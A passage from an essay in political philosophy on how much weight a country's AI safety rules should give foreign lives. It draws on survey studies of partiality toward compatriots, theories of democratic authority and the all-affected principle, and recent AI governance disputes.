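Agencies infer the value of a statistical life from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. The rule in the running example lowers each citizen's risk by 1 in 20,000, so the figure fits reasonably well. It fits large risks much less well. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 10 per cent chance of death would be worth $1.3 million, which most families couldn't raise. Jones's model partly allows for this, because in it each further dollar a person gives up reduces their welfare more than the last.

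The formula also leaves out what the survivors would lose. If, as supposed earlier, the disaster would make every survivor's life a fifth worse, each citizen's expected loss is 2.8 times as large. The domestic benefit of halving the risk rises from $221 billion to about $620 billion, and the $500 billion rule passes even with w at 0. How bad life would be for the survivors can therefore matter as much as the value of foreign lives.

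A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone has the same expected toll as a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person in ten, so the formula gives both the same threshold. But many people think extinction is worse because it also ends the future. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and 50 per cent did so when prompted to consider the long-term consequences. Accepting this view wouldn't necessarily require a higher w, since a country that counted only its own people could still include its future citizens.

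A safety rule can also cause deaths by delaying a cure. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) calculates how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept for the benefits of AI. The acceptable risk is 33 per cent if extra wealth keeps much of its value as people get richer, but 2 per cent or less if it quickly loses its value. If AI would also halve death rates, even people for whom extra wealth quickly loses its value should accept a risk of about 25 per cent. This assumes that dying of cancer and dying with everyone else are equally bad, which someone who cares about humanity's survival would deny.

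D and F in the formula should therefore be net of any lives lost because of the rule. Suppose the $500 billion rule delays a cure that would have saved 5,000 citizens and 150,000 foreigners. The rule then saves a net 12,000 lives at home and 243,000 abroad, and the lowest weight at which it passes doubles to about 0.11.

Whether a host adopts a rule also depends on its income. If a host with 340 million people were so poor that it valued a life at $2.6 million, it would have to give foreign lives a weight (w) of 0.055 to adopt the $100 billion rule. The richer host adopts the same rule counting only domestic lives, even though the danger and the number of lives saved are the same. A poor host that rejects the rule may therefore care about foreigners as much as a rich host that adopts it.

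## How citizens weigh foreign lives

The $500 billion rule passes if the host's government counts 18 foreigners' lives as worth at least one citizen's. Viscusi would base the foreign weight, w, on how much citizens care about foreigners, which researchers have tried to measure in several ways. People who divide money between a compatriot and a foreigner act as if w were about 0.6, while Americans who imagine a war with Iran act as if it were about 0.01. Yet nearly everyone leans towards calling harm to foreigners and harm to compatriots equally bad when asked to compare them in a survey.

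### Money and jobs

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, asked 63,788 people in 60 countries to imagine giving away $1,000 or a comparable local sum. In one question, respondents divided the money between a random stranger from their own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world. Both strangers had the same standard of living, and respondents could keep nothing. Averaged across countries, respondents gave 37.5 per cent to the stranger from anywhere in the world.

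To interpret such shares, Cappelen and colleagues assume that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who has received twice as much. A person who wants to do the most good, by her own weighting, then divides the money in proportion to the two weights. The compatriot receives 62.5 per cent, so

w = 37.5 / 62.5 = 0.6

If extra money lost value faster, so that a dollar mattered only a quarter as much to someone with twice the money, the same split would imply a w of 0.36.

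The average also hides large differences between people. Respondents answered similar questions about relatives, friends, neighbours and people of their own religion or ethnic group. Across all the questions, they divided the money equally in half the decisions and gave everything to the closer person in 15 per cent. An equal split implies a weight of 1, and giving everything to the closer person implies a weight of 0, so the average of 0.6 may describe rather few people.

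The interviewers asked half the respondents what they thought was morally right instead of what they would do. This reduced the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points, so most people who favour those closer to them seem to think they should.

Mutz and Lee (2020), in *How Much is One American Worth?*, asked 2,350 Americans and 2,000 Canadians how strongly they supported a trade policy that would affect jobs at home and in a trading partner. Some respondents read that their own country would lose jobs and the trading partner would gain them, and others read the reverse. The ratio also varied, up to 1,000 foreign jobs for each job at home.

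Mutz and Lee report in a draft of the article that Canadians supported the two policies about equally when ten foreign jobs were at stake for each Canadian one, which implies a w of about 0.1. Americans still preferred the policy that favoured Americans when 1,000 foreign jobs were at stake for each American one, which would put w below 0.001.

The American figure is hard to take literally. In both countries, even a thousandfold change in the number of jobs moved average support by less than one point on a four-point scale. Respondents apparently noticed which country won but paid little attention to by how much. If so, they weren't multiplying foreign jobs by any particular number.

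Some respondents even seemed to count foreigners' gains as a loss. American Republicans liked the policy better when the trading partner lost jobs than when it gained them too, even though the United States gained the same number either way. That would make w negative, which no theory discussed so far would justify. Canadians, by contrast, liked the policy best when both countries gained jobs.

### Benefits and harm in eight countries

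Many people accept a duty not to harm foreigners but reject a duty to aid them, so they may favor their compatriots less when harm is at stake than when money is. Bai, Gauri and Fiske tested this in *Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection* (2021). They asked 5,772 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, Guatemala, Colombia, Spain, the United Kingdom, Germany, China and Japan, to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

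Five of the statements concern sharing benefits. One is that citizens should accept a lower standard of living if this makes the world more equal, and another is that it is wrong to always put citizens before people in other countries. The average rating was 3.39, and 46 per cent of respondents scored above the midpoint of 3.5.

The other four statements concern harm. One is that our soldiers accidentally killing foreign civilians is just as bad as foreign soldiers accidentally killing our civilians. The average answer was 5.27, and 95 per cent of respondents answered above the midpoint.

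Countries differed on both scales. Americans were the least willing to share benefits, with an average of 2.93, and Spaniards were the most willing, with 4.01. Japan had the lowest average on harm, 4.55, which was still well above the midpoint.

These results fit Rajczi's suspicion that many Americans deny positive duties to poor foreigners but accept negative ones. However, three of the five statements about benefits involve citizens accepting a lower standard of living, while none of the statements about harm involves giving up anything. People may have agreed with the statements about harm because they involved no sacrifice. It would have been fairer to ask people whether citizens should accept a lower standard of living to stop their own companies from endangering foreigners.

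Calling two deaths equally bad doesn't commit anyone to a w of 1 either. A Spaniard can think that an earthquake in Chile is as bad as one in Spain and still want the Spanish government to rescue Spaniards first. One of the four statements about harm is about whether a distasteful joke about foreigners is as inappropriate as one about fellow citizens, and so doesn't concern injury.

Bai and colleagues then checked whether the two attitudes predict different choices. Each participant divided $1 between a national education charity, such as Teach for America, and its international counterpart, Teach for All. People who scored one point higher on the benefits scale gave Teach for All 4 percentage points more, and those who scored one point higher on the harm scale gave it 1 percentage point more.

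The same people also considered pushing an immigrant off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five citizens. Approval was 0.37 points lower on a six-point scale for each additional point on the harm scale, but it did not vary with the benefits score, so the two attitudes seem distinct. We can't tell from this how much the man's nationality mattered, because someone who won't push an immigrant might not push a citizen either. The immigrant also lives in the country, so he isn't an outsider in the way the shopkeeper in Accra is.

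Two of the study's policy questions are closer to the running example. People with higher harm scores were more willing to boycott companies that manufacture abroad to take advantage of weaker safety standards, and more supportive of their country cutting its carbon emissions. Benefits scores predicted neither view. Both policies could cost consumers money to protect foreigners from harm that the consumers' own country helps cause, so this is the study's best evidence that concern about harm persists when acting on it could be expensive. But it shows only which respondents were more supportive, not how much any of them would pay.

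In August 2020, Bai and colleagues also ran two small experiments about Covid-19. They showed 100 Americans one petition for vaccinating the world and another for vaccinating Americans, and let them click a mock retweet button as often as they liked. The petition with more clicks would go to members of Congress. The share of clicks for the world petition rose by 13 percentage points for each extra point on the harm scale and by 7 for each extra point on the benefits scale. Another 100 Americans chose between similar petitions about masks. In that experiment, the share rose by 16 percentage points for each extra point on the benefits scale, but scores on the harm scale did not predict it.

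Bai and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that Americans saw masks as a way to help others and vaccines as protection for the recipient. They say they hadn't predicted the pattern, which first appeared in a preliminary survey. Their explanation seems strained, because each petition would give foreigners something that protects them from a disease. A country that keeps its vaccines may be selfish, but it doesn't infect anyone by doing so. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people weigh harm that their own country causes.

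Attitudes to sharing benefits are also easy to change, at least for a short time. In a further experiment with 1,162 Americans, one group read eight sentences in favour of helping people everywhere and the other read eight in favour of helping Americans first. Participants wrote about each sentence and then divided a real dollar among charities. The first group gave 50 per cent to international charities, and the second gave 38 per cent. Under the formula used for the $1,000 task, these shares imply a w of 1 and a w of about 0.61. The conversion is rough, since a dollar hardly affects what a large charity needs. A government that wanted to adopt its citizens' weight would have to decide whether to measure it before or after they had heard arguments like these.

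### Killing foreigners in war

The results look very different when people consider killing foreigners in a war. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked a US ship and killed thousands of service members. According to The Journalist's Resource, the 780 respondents had to choose between a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and an air strike that would kill Iranian civilians. Depending on the version, the strike was nuclear and killed either 100,000 or 2 million civilians, or it was conventional and killed 100,000.

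Most respondents preferred either of the strikes that killed 100,000 civilians to the ground war. When the strike would kill 2 million, 52.3 per cent preferred the ground war. If they were simply minimising weighted deaths, they would choose the strike whenever

w × Iranian deaths < 20,000

Choosing the strike that killed 100,000 then implies a w below 0.2, and choosing the one that killed 2 million implies a w below 0.01. Respondents were almost evenly divided over the strike that killed 2 million, so the median respondent's w was slightly above 0.01.

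Another question in the same survey suggests an even lower weight. Respondents said whether they would support a president who ordered the strike, even if they preferred another option. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that just over 59 per cent would support a nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. As with the jobs, a much larger number made little difference. Sagan concluded that Americans' support for sparing noncombatants is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war" (Stanford News, 2017).

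But respondents were weighing more than deaths. Iran had started the war, the strike might end it, and the Americans it would save were soldiers. War on the Rocks suggests that a desire for retribution may explain some of the answers, and some respondents wrote that Iranian civilians were somehow to blame or less than human. When the researchers offered a settlement that would take power away from Iran's supreme leader without prosecuting him, about as many people chose it as chose the nuclear strike that killed 100,000. A low w in this survey therefore doesn't mean respondents would kill a hundred foreigners whenever it saved one American.

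The swimmer's case suggested a cleaner test, in which the killing stays the same and only the victim's nationality changes. Sagan and Valentino came close to this in *Weighing Lives in War*, a survey experiment about a fictional US military operation in Afghanistan. Americans were more willing to accept foreign than American civilian deaths as a side effect of destroying an important target. They were also less willing to risk soldiers' lives to spare foreigners. So at least in war, many people treat the duty not to kill as weaker toward foreigners.

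Respondents were also more willing to accept the deaths of Afghans than of civilians from a neutral country such as India. Nearly all the foreigners in the running example are like the Indians, since they aren't at war with the host and don't live where it is fighting.

Many respondents valued compatriots' lives much more than foreigners' even though they recognised that doing so is morally problematic. In the $1,000 task, by contrast, people's answers barely changed when the interviewer asked what was right. People may be more comfortable defending partiality when giving money away than when accepting deaths.

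### Who should die for whom

In the war studies, Americans chose between Americans and foreigners, so loyalty to their own country could affect their answers. *Choosing victims* (Białek, Fugelsang and Friedman, 2018) avoided this by asking 558 people in the United States, over three experiments, about soldiers from other countries. Participants played a NATO general who could save three trapped soldiers by sending a fourth on a suicide mission. If the three were Latvian, for example, the general could send another Latvian or an Estonian.

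Participants leaned towards sending a man of the same nationality as the soldiers he would save, but showed no such preference for a man of the same age or birth month. Białek and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | Matching by nationality or by age | 0.32 |
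| 2 | 206 | Matching by nationality or by month of birth | 0.75 |
| 3 | 202 | Three soldiers who could still be saved, or three already dead | 0.54 |

In the last experiment, the preference disappeared if the three soldiers were already dead and the fourth would only complete their mission.

A foreign weight can't be estimated from these results, because both possible victims were foreigners to the participants. Białek and colleagues conclude that people see members of a nation as interchangeable, so that one Latvian can more easily stand in for another. But participants may have thought it fairer for the group that gains from a sacrifice to provide the victim. That would also explain why they had no preference when there was nobody left to save.

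If fairness is the explanation, it counts against the host in the running example, because the company's products would mostly benefit the host's citizens, while nearly all the people it endangers are foreigners. Allowing this would be a little like sacrificing an Estonian to save three Latvians money. However, the experiments can't distinguish fairness from interchangeability, and participants never considered a sacrifice for money.

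### Why the figures differ

The table shows the weights that follow from each study, taken literally.

| Study | What people compared | Implied w |
|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and colleagues | Hypothetical money for a compatriot or a foreigner | About 0.6 |
| Bai and colleagues | A real dollar for national or international charities | 0.61 or 1, depending on what they had just read |
| Mutz and Lee, Canada | Canadian and foreign jobs | About 0.1 |
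| Mutz and Lee, United States | American and foreign jobs | Below 0.001 |
| Sagan and Valentino, Iran | American soldiers and Iranian civilians | About 0.01 |

These differences are large enough to change policy. The $500 billion rule passes if w is at least 0.055, so the host would adopt it using the weight from the $1,000 task or the Canadian survey, but reject it using the weight from the Iran survey.

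The distinction between harm and benefit can't explain the pattern by itself. People say they are less partial about harm in peacetime, but the lowest weight for foreign lives comes from a study in which participants chose whether to kill. Competition between the two countries seems to matter more. Mutz and Lee describe a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Felicia Pratto and Demis Glasford, in which Americans valued American and foreign lives equally when the outcomes for the two nations didn't compete, but valued American lives more when they did.

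Enemies in a war are competing by definition, and many people also see trade as a contest. About half the Americans in the jobs study already believed that trade took jobs from the United States and gave them to other countries, while 27 per cent of the Canadians believed the same about Canada. A safety rule for a dangerous technology protects citizens and foreigners together, so it doesn't require choosing between their lives, although there is still a trade-off between citizens' money and foreigners' safety. If the government describes the technology as a race against a hostile rival, citizens may move closer to weighing foreign lives as they would in a war.

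In the $1,000 task, respondents chose the numbers themselves, but in the studies of jobs and war the researchers chose them, and respondents hardly reacted when they changed. The weights from those studies therefore also depend partly on which numbers the researchers picked. If support for a strike is much the same at 100,000 deaths and at 2 million, it might be much the same at 4 million, and the implied weight would then be half what it is at 2 million.

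A forced choice can also make a slight preference look like a strong one. Someone who values a foreigner's life at 99% of a compatriot's will pick the compatriot every time if she can save only one. If she instead divides money between the two, she can show how small her preference is.

Hypothetical questions may be less of a problem when only small sums of money are at stake. Cappelen and colleagues cite a review of many experiments, which found that people favour their own group about equally whether the stakes are real or hypothetical. Nobody can run that comparison for an air strike, and for ethical reasons Bai and colleagues left out real decisions to harm people.

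Whether respondents can keep the money makes more difference. Participants in the eight-country study gave 19 percentage points less to the international charity when they had that option. The $1,000 task doesn't let respondents keep any of the money, so it measures how they rank other people, not how much they would give up for them. But in the running example, citizens would have to pay for the safety rule themselves.

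None of these studies covers a technology that might kill people in every country. In that case, the foreigners are neither enemies nor rivals for jobs, the citizens are in danger too, and probably nobody will die. The peacetime results seem more relevant to this case than the results about Iran, but none of the weights in the table is likely to apply exactly.

### From attitudes to permission

Surveys can help a government predict whether voters would tolerate a rule. A government that settles for a lower w to avoid losing an election needs to know how much lower, and a survey about this particular risk could help. Surveys can also test what politicians say about the public. Many people divide money equally between strangers at home and abroad, and 95 per cent lean towards calling harm to foreigners equally bad. These findings would be hard to reconcile with a minister's claim that her voters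 give foreign lives no weight.

These results are harder to use as Viscusi proposes, to measure what foreigners' survival is worth to citizens. His method requires an estimate of how much citizens would pay, but the 0.6 weight only compares their concern for foreigners with their concern for compatriots. Someone who cares deeply about both groups could have the same weight as someone who hardly cares about either. The first might willingly pay the $820 that the $500 billion rule requires from each citizen for foreigners' safety, while the second might pay nothing.

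People may also want their government to act differently from how they act themselves. Cappelen and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that their government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than the poor elsewhere, and the average answer lay between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Many who would give a foreign stranger a good share of their own gift evidently didn't want officials to do the same. As in the ambulance example, that could reflect a belief in the division of labour rather than a low w.

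Suppose, however, that a perfect survey found that every citizen of the host sets w at 0.01 for lethal risk. The government still wouldn't know whether it may let the company endanger the shopkeeper in Accra, because the survey measured only its citizens' preferences and she is the one who might die. A similar survey of white voters in Mississippi in 1930 would probably have found that they gave black lives a low weight. Even if it described those voters accurately, it would have been no evidence that the state was entitled to let a factory poison its black neighbours.

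Some respondents thought their own partiality was morally problematic. A government that cited their answers as permission to discount foreign lives would be relying on a preference they didn't defend.

Common attitudes can still carry some weight in a moral argument. Philosophers often appeal to cases such as the coastguard and the swimmer, and those appeals would be weaker if only philosophers shared the intuition. People in eight countries broadly agree that harm to foreigners is as bad as harm to compatriots, which suggests that the intuition isn't peculiar to one profession or culture. The war studies point the other way, because they show people giving up much of that impartiality when their own soldiers are in danger. But fear and anger are common reasons to distrust a judgement, so people's views about a wartime enemy are a poor guide to how a safety ministry may treat foreigners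 in peacetime.

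## What voters can authorise a government to do about frontier AI

Suppose the company in the running example develops frontier AI, and the host country holds an election over how to regulate it. One party promises safety tests that would cost every citizen money and mostly save foreign lives, and the other promises to leave the company alone. Whichever party wins will claim a mandate. If the first wins, citizens who voted against it may ask what right their neighbours had to spend their money on people abroad. If the second wins, the shopkeeper in Accra may ask what right anyone had to risk her life.

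### Spending citizens' money only on citizens

The mandate view holds that officials may spend their citizens' money and opportunities only for those citizens. It resembles Kennan's argument that a government is an agent and not a principal, but it concerns what voters have authorised. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues against the underlying idea that a state is an association for the mutual advantage of its members. *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy* (Arvan 2009) explains that Buchanan distinguishes a simple version of this idea, in which the state must always act in its citizens' best interests, from a democratic version, in which it must do what they democratically decide.

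The simple version forbids the first party's tests if they cost citizens more than the safety those citizens gain is worth, even if 90 per cent of citizens vote for them. That is hard to believe, since people can want their state to protect foreigners just as they can want it to protect whales. Economists who measure altruistic willingness to pay assume that people can have such preferences. The outvoted minority has to pay too, but it also pays for museums it never visits. The democratic version therefore seems better. It lets the first party carry out its promise, but unfortunately it also lets the second party carry out its own.

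Buchanan's main objection is that, on either version, there would be nothing wrong with a world in which no state ever stopped a genocide abroad, as long as intervening wouldn't benefit the state's own citizens or they didn't want their state to intervene. Arvan replies that Buchanan has misdescribed the best-known defenders of the idea. John Locke thought that people form states to protect their own rights better, but also that everyone already has a duty to preserve the rights of all humankind. Arvan finds a similar structure in Rawls. A state has internal legitimacy if it can justify its power to its own members, and external legitimacy if it can justify that power to everyone else, which requires it to promote basic human rights.

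This is a good defence of Locke and Rawls, but it means dropping the claim that officials may act only for citizens. If a state has duties to outsiders before anyone votes, its officials need no special permission to fulfil them. Arvan's distinction also clarifies what the election justifies. A fair win helps justify the new government's power to the people who took part, but does nothing to justify it to the shopkeeper.

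Soldiers may also die stopping a genocide, whereas restraining the company costs citizens money and delays some products. Someone can therefore think that voters may refuse to send an army abroad but must restrain the company. If the company had no right to endanger foreigners, its customers were never entitled to the savings from doing so, and restraining it does not take something from citizens to give to foreigners, as the mandate view assumes.

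### Permissions voters don't have

On the rights-limited view, voters can't give their government a permission they don't have themselves, just as the pensioners couldn't authorise their manager to burn down a rival firm's warehouse.

One objection is that if voters can give a government powers no private citizen has, such as taxing and imprisoning people, perhaps they can also give it the power to endanger foreigners. But a state usually defends taxes and prisons by pointing out that the people subject to them share in the benefits and can help to change the law. Neither is true of the shopkeeper. Goodin's legal examples suggest that a state's special powers over its citizens mostly don't extend to foreigners abroad.

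The view also permits some risks. Residents of a block of flats may put flowerpots on their balconies, although a pot occasionally falls, and they may ask the caretaker to do it for them. Similarly, voters may authorise activities that put foreigners at some risk, if the risk is part of a fair exchange or the activity brings those foreigners a large enough benefit. Voters can choose among such activities, but they can't make other risks to foreigners permissible by voting for them.

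Voters have much more authority over the danger to themselves. In the running example, they could decide, after a fair debate, to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death in return for cheaper products. Citizens who lost the vote would at least have had a chance to win it, and they could try again at the next election. So the vote might justify the 34,000 expected deaths at home. The 786,000 expected deaths abroad would need a separate justification, however large the majority.

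If a minister's party won by promising to leave the company alone, the rights-limited view implies that the promise was wrong, but it doesn't give her legal powers that parliament has refused her. She can still use the powers she has, publish an estimate of the deaths expected abroad, argue for a new law or resign. If she ignored the law, she would be claiming an authority that nobody gave her, and the next minister could use the same excuse for something worse.

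### Giving a say to everyone affected

One could change who votes instead of limiting what voters may authorise. A democracy can't choose its first electorate by voting, because somebody would have to decide who could take part in that vote. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) looks for a principle for deciding who should get a vote. Countries usually give the vote to people who share a territory or a history. He thinks they do this because such people tend to affect one another's interests, so the test should be whose interests are affected. For example, a fishing quota may bind only one country's boats but affect everyone who fishes for the same stock.

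Officials cannot enfranchise only the people whom a decision actually affects, because they would have to know the result before they could list the voters. If the host bans the technology, the company's customers lose something, and if it doesn't, other people may die. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. Almost any proposal might get onto the agenda, so the list keeps growing. He concludes that the principle ideally means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

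Goodin knows that this is impractical and suggests international law under which people could claim compensation for harm to their interests. That may work for fishing quotas, but nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but objects that a principle that includes everybody can't draw boundaries between electorates.

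The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the all-affected principle its usual modern wording, noticed the problem too. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections. Fung and Gray (2024) are more sympathetic in *The All-Affected Principle*. They discuss a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the sky to cool the planet. Some countries benefit and others get worse storms. None of them has a vote in Texas, so some send spies and one sends soldiers.

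The objection that the principle includes everyone has less force here than it does in general, because the technology would put everybody in danger and foreigners could have a say over the laboratory's licence without having one over the host's schools. The harder problem is how much say each person should have. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. If everyone had the same amount at stake, foreigners in the running example would hold about 96 per cent of the votes. If each citizen had twice as much at stake as a foreigner, because of jobs and taxes as well as safety, foreigners would still hold about 92 per cent. Citizens would hold half the votes only if each had 23 times as much at stake as a foreigner.

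A worldwide vote wouldn't necessarily protect the shopkeeper. Suppose the technology would bring cures to 4.2 billion people and nothing to the other 4 billion. The first group could outvote the second and let the company continue, and the second would face the same 1 in 10,000 risk for no benefit. Fung and Gray report a similar objection from Anna Stilz, that a minority such as the Navajo in the United States may lack the votes to defend its interests. The losers would have had a say, which the shopkeeper doesn't have now, but they would still need rights that a majority can't remove.

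Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues for a very large electorate without relying on affected interests. He thinks a democracy must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through a political process in which they can take part. Border guards coerce foreigners, so foreigners should have a say in the rules about borders. A laboratory accident might kill the shopkeeper without coercing her, so the argument doesn't directly cover such accidents. But it seems to cover the police who would turn back inspectors sent by her government. If so, foreigners would have a claim to a say in whether inspectors may enter, which might protect them better than a vote for the host's parliament.

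Rodin (2025) gives a realist reply to Abizadeh in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*. He thinks Abizadeh makes legitimacy a question that nobody can ever settle, and that a democracy needs to be legitimate only in the eyes of its own citizens. That may be right about when citizens must accept their government's rule, but it doesn't follow that the government may endanger people it doesn't rule.

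### Miller's defence of bounded democracies

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, defends electorates with fairly stable borders. When the same people vote together on many issues, those who lose today can expect to win on something else. Voters who feel some solidarity are also more likely to compromise and to obey laws they dislike. A new electorate for every decision would lose these advantages. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, raises similar concerns about the size and stability of electorates. She notes that differences in citizens' money, knowledge and free time already make political influence less equal, and that these differences are much larger across the world than within one country.

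Miller also denies that having an interest in a decision entitles someone to help make it. A job applicant cares a great deal about who gets the job, but she can only demand that the selection committee give her application due consideration, not that it give her a seat. Miller thinks outsiders can usually demand the same consideration from a foreign government. He thinks the government should also consult them in some cases, and in a few let them take part in the decision.

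This is persuasive about voting, but the example helps the host less than it first seems to. The applicant stays off the committee because she would favour herself. The host's voters would get the products and the tax revenue, so they are more like applicants who appointed themselves to the committee. The shopkeeper might accept having no vote if impartial people were deciding, but she has good reason to object when the only voters are those who gain most from the risk.

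Miller distinguishes who decides, where the decision applies and which issues the deciding body controls, and he thinks democracy works best when these fit together. They don't fit in the running example, because one country decides for the world. His theory allows more than one remedy. The host could add 7.86 billion voters, or it could keep its schools and taxes under national control and give the licensing of the most dangerous systems to an international body. Miller accepts that states can negotiate valuable international rules even if no electorate controls them directly, so his defence of bounded democracies doesn't imply that the host should decide alone.

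Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence than a vote, including a right to speak in a public debate and a duty on officials to review how their decisions affect outsiders. The host could let foreign governments give evidence before it licensed the company, and require its regulator to answer them in writing. The shopkeeper would have no veto, but the regulator would find it harder to overlook her.

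### Three kinds of AI rule

How much authority a government needs to protect foreigners depends on the rule.

- A home-protecting rule is worth its cost to citizens for their own safety, and happens to protect others too.
- An outsider-protecting rule stops harm to foreigners at a net cost to citizens.
- A benefit-sharing rule gives foreigners access to the technology or to some of the wealth it creates.

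One law can include both home-protecting and outsider-protecting measures. In the earlier example, a $100 billion rule halved the risk and saved citizens' lives worth $221 billion, so it was home-protecting. Removing the remaining risk cost another $400 billion and saved citizens' lives worth another $221 billion. That step was outsider-protecting, at a net cost to citizens of $179 billion, or about $530 each.

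The table shows how each philosophy treats the three kinds of rule. The realist column describes the strongest form of realism, which holds that states owe outsiders nothing.

| Kind of rule | Cosmopolitanism | Statism | Political realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-protecting | Requires it, unless it does foreigners more harm than good | Requires it, within the same limit on harming foreigners | Requires it |
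| Outsider-protecting | Requires it if the total benefit justifies the cost, perhaps up to a cap on sacrifice | Requires it if the host shares in imposing a wrongful risk, and otherwise allows it | Forbids it, unless the host gets enough in return |
| Benefit-sharing | Requires it where it would do the most good, though not equal shares for everyone | Allows it, and requires some help for people in extreme need | Forbids gifts, but allows payment for something the host wants |

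A realist who also accepted the democratic version of the mandate view would let voters approve either of the last two kinds for foreigners' sake. A statist who thinks the host is only failing to protect foreigners could still favour a rule to protect them, but could give priority to domestic schools and clinics.

Benefit-sharing can also do harm if donors don't listen to the people they want to help. Fung and Gray describe the Gates Foundation's support for AIDS treatment in Botswana, about $100 million in total. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant and maternal deaths rose, and some people blame the foundation's higher pay for drawing doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. AI could have similar side effects. Abungu and colleagues expect automation to threaten jobs, such as telemarketing, that rich countries have moved to poorer ones. Free access to a model might help a clinic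 in Accra while a nearby call centre closes. The people living there are better placed than the company to judge whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

### What polls and speeches can show

If most citizens told pollsters they wanted stricter AI rules, a minister wouldn't know which kind they wanted, because voters worried about their children, their jobs or people in Ghana could all give the same answer. To measure support for the step in the example that protects outsiders, a pollster would have to ask whether people would accept a net cost of about $530 each to save an expected 393,000 lives abroad. Questions about foreign aid are not a good substitute. Most people in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues wanted their government to focus on the poor at home, but they weren't asked about a danger from their own country's companies.

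If a poll in Ghana found that most Ghanaians opposed the company's work, the host could hardly presume that they consented to it. If most were in favour, that would be some evidence that they thought the benefits worth the risk, but a thousand respondents can't consent for everyone else. On the democratic version of the mandate view, a poll of the host's own citizens matters most. On the rights-limited view, such a poll can help to show which risks they accept for themselves and what they would pay to protect others, but the result can't make it permissible to endanger the shopkeeper.

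In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and later that month he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. American voters can authorise their president to refuse a world regulator, because a country can restrain its own companies through its own laws, but they can't authorise him to do so while leaving a serious, unjustified danger to outsiders in place. Any objection to his position therefore depends on what the United States does instead.

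The US government has intervened for reasons of national security. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* describes an executive order of June 2026 that requires American companies to give the government access to their newest models before release. Officials looking for threats to Americans would probably also find many of the threats to everybody else. But they might miss a danger that falls mainly abroad, or decide that preventing it isn't their job.

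Ten days after that order, the government told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after the company agreed to stronger safeguards. The cutoff may have protected foreigners from misuse of the models, but it also took a useful product away from them without asking. Fried reports that Europeans mostly discussed their dependence on a technology that Washington could switch off. An official French advisory council said the episode had made a "kill switch" real.

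### The voice outsiders have now

A foreign government can try to protect its people by controlling what companies sell them. In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, began generating thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people who hadn't consented, including children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and the European Commission ordered the social network X to preserve its documents. xAI then blocked such images where they were illegal. Indonesia's ban couldn't stop people elsewhere from using Grok.

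Market rules are even less useful against a catastrophe. If Ghana banned a dangerous model, somebody in another country could still use it to design a virus that reached Ghana. A country with a large market has more power, because a company may not want to lose its customers there. Its government could refuse to admit any model that hadn't passed safety tests before being released anywhere in the world. A company can block certain images in one country, but if it makes the model itself safer in order to pass the tests, people in other countries benefit too. The company could also give up the market, which is easier if the market is small. Abungu and colleagues note that poorer countries have little bargaining power and already depend heavily on richer ones.

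Parliamentary inquiries, like the Australian hearing about OpenAI's agent, can embarrass a company but can't stop its work. Treaties could do more, since a host country could agree to inspections by signing one. However, the host can refuse to sign, and many countries have no part in the talks. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, cites a 2024 UN count in which 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He sees the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a place where all countries could negotiate limits on extreme risks, and would have the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review which systems the limits should cover.

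Just Security proposes an arrangement faster than a treaty organisation, in which national AI safety institutes, including China's equivalent, would commit to sharing information within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border. Separate agreements would oblige governments to respond as far as their own laws allowed. This would be valuable in a cyberattack that spread over several days, but would help less in a disaster that gave no warning. The host country would still decide whether to license the company.

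### Is a coalition of democracies too narrow?

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for governments to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to block those the testers judged an unacceptable risk. He also proposed that democracies coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes the tests but thinks the coalition is too narrow, because a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. The coalition would also need to verify what happens in places where its members have no access, and to win compliance from countries that had no part in writing its rules.

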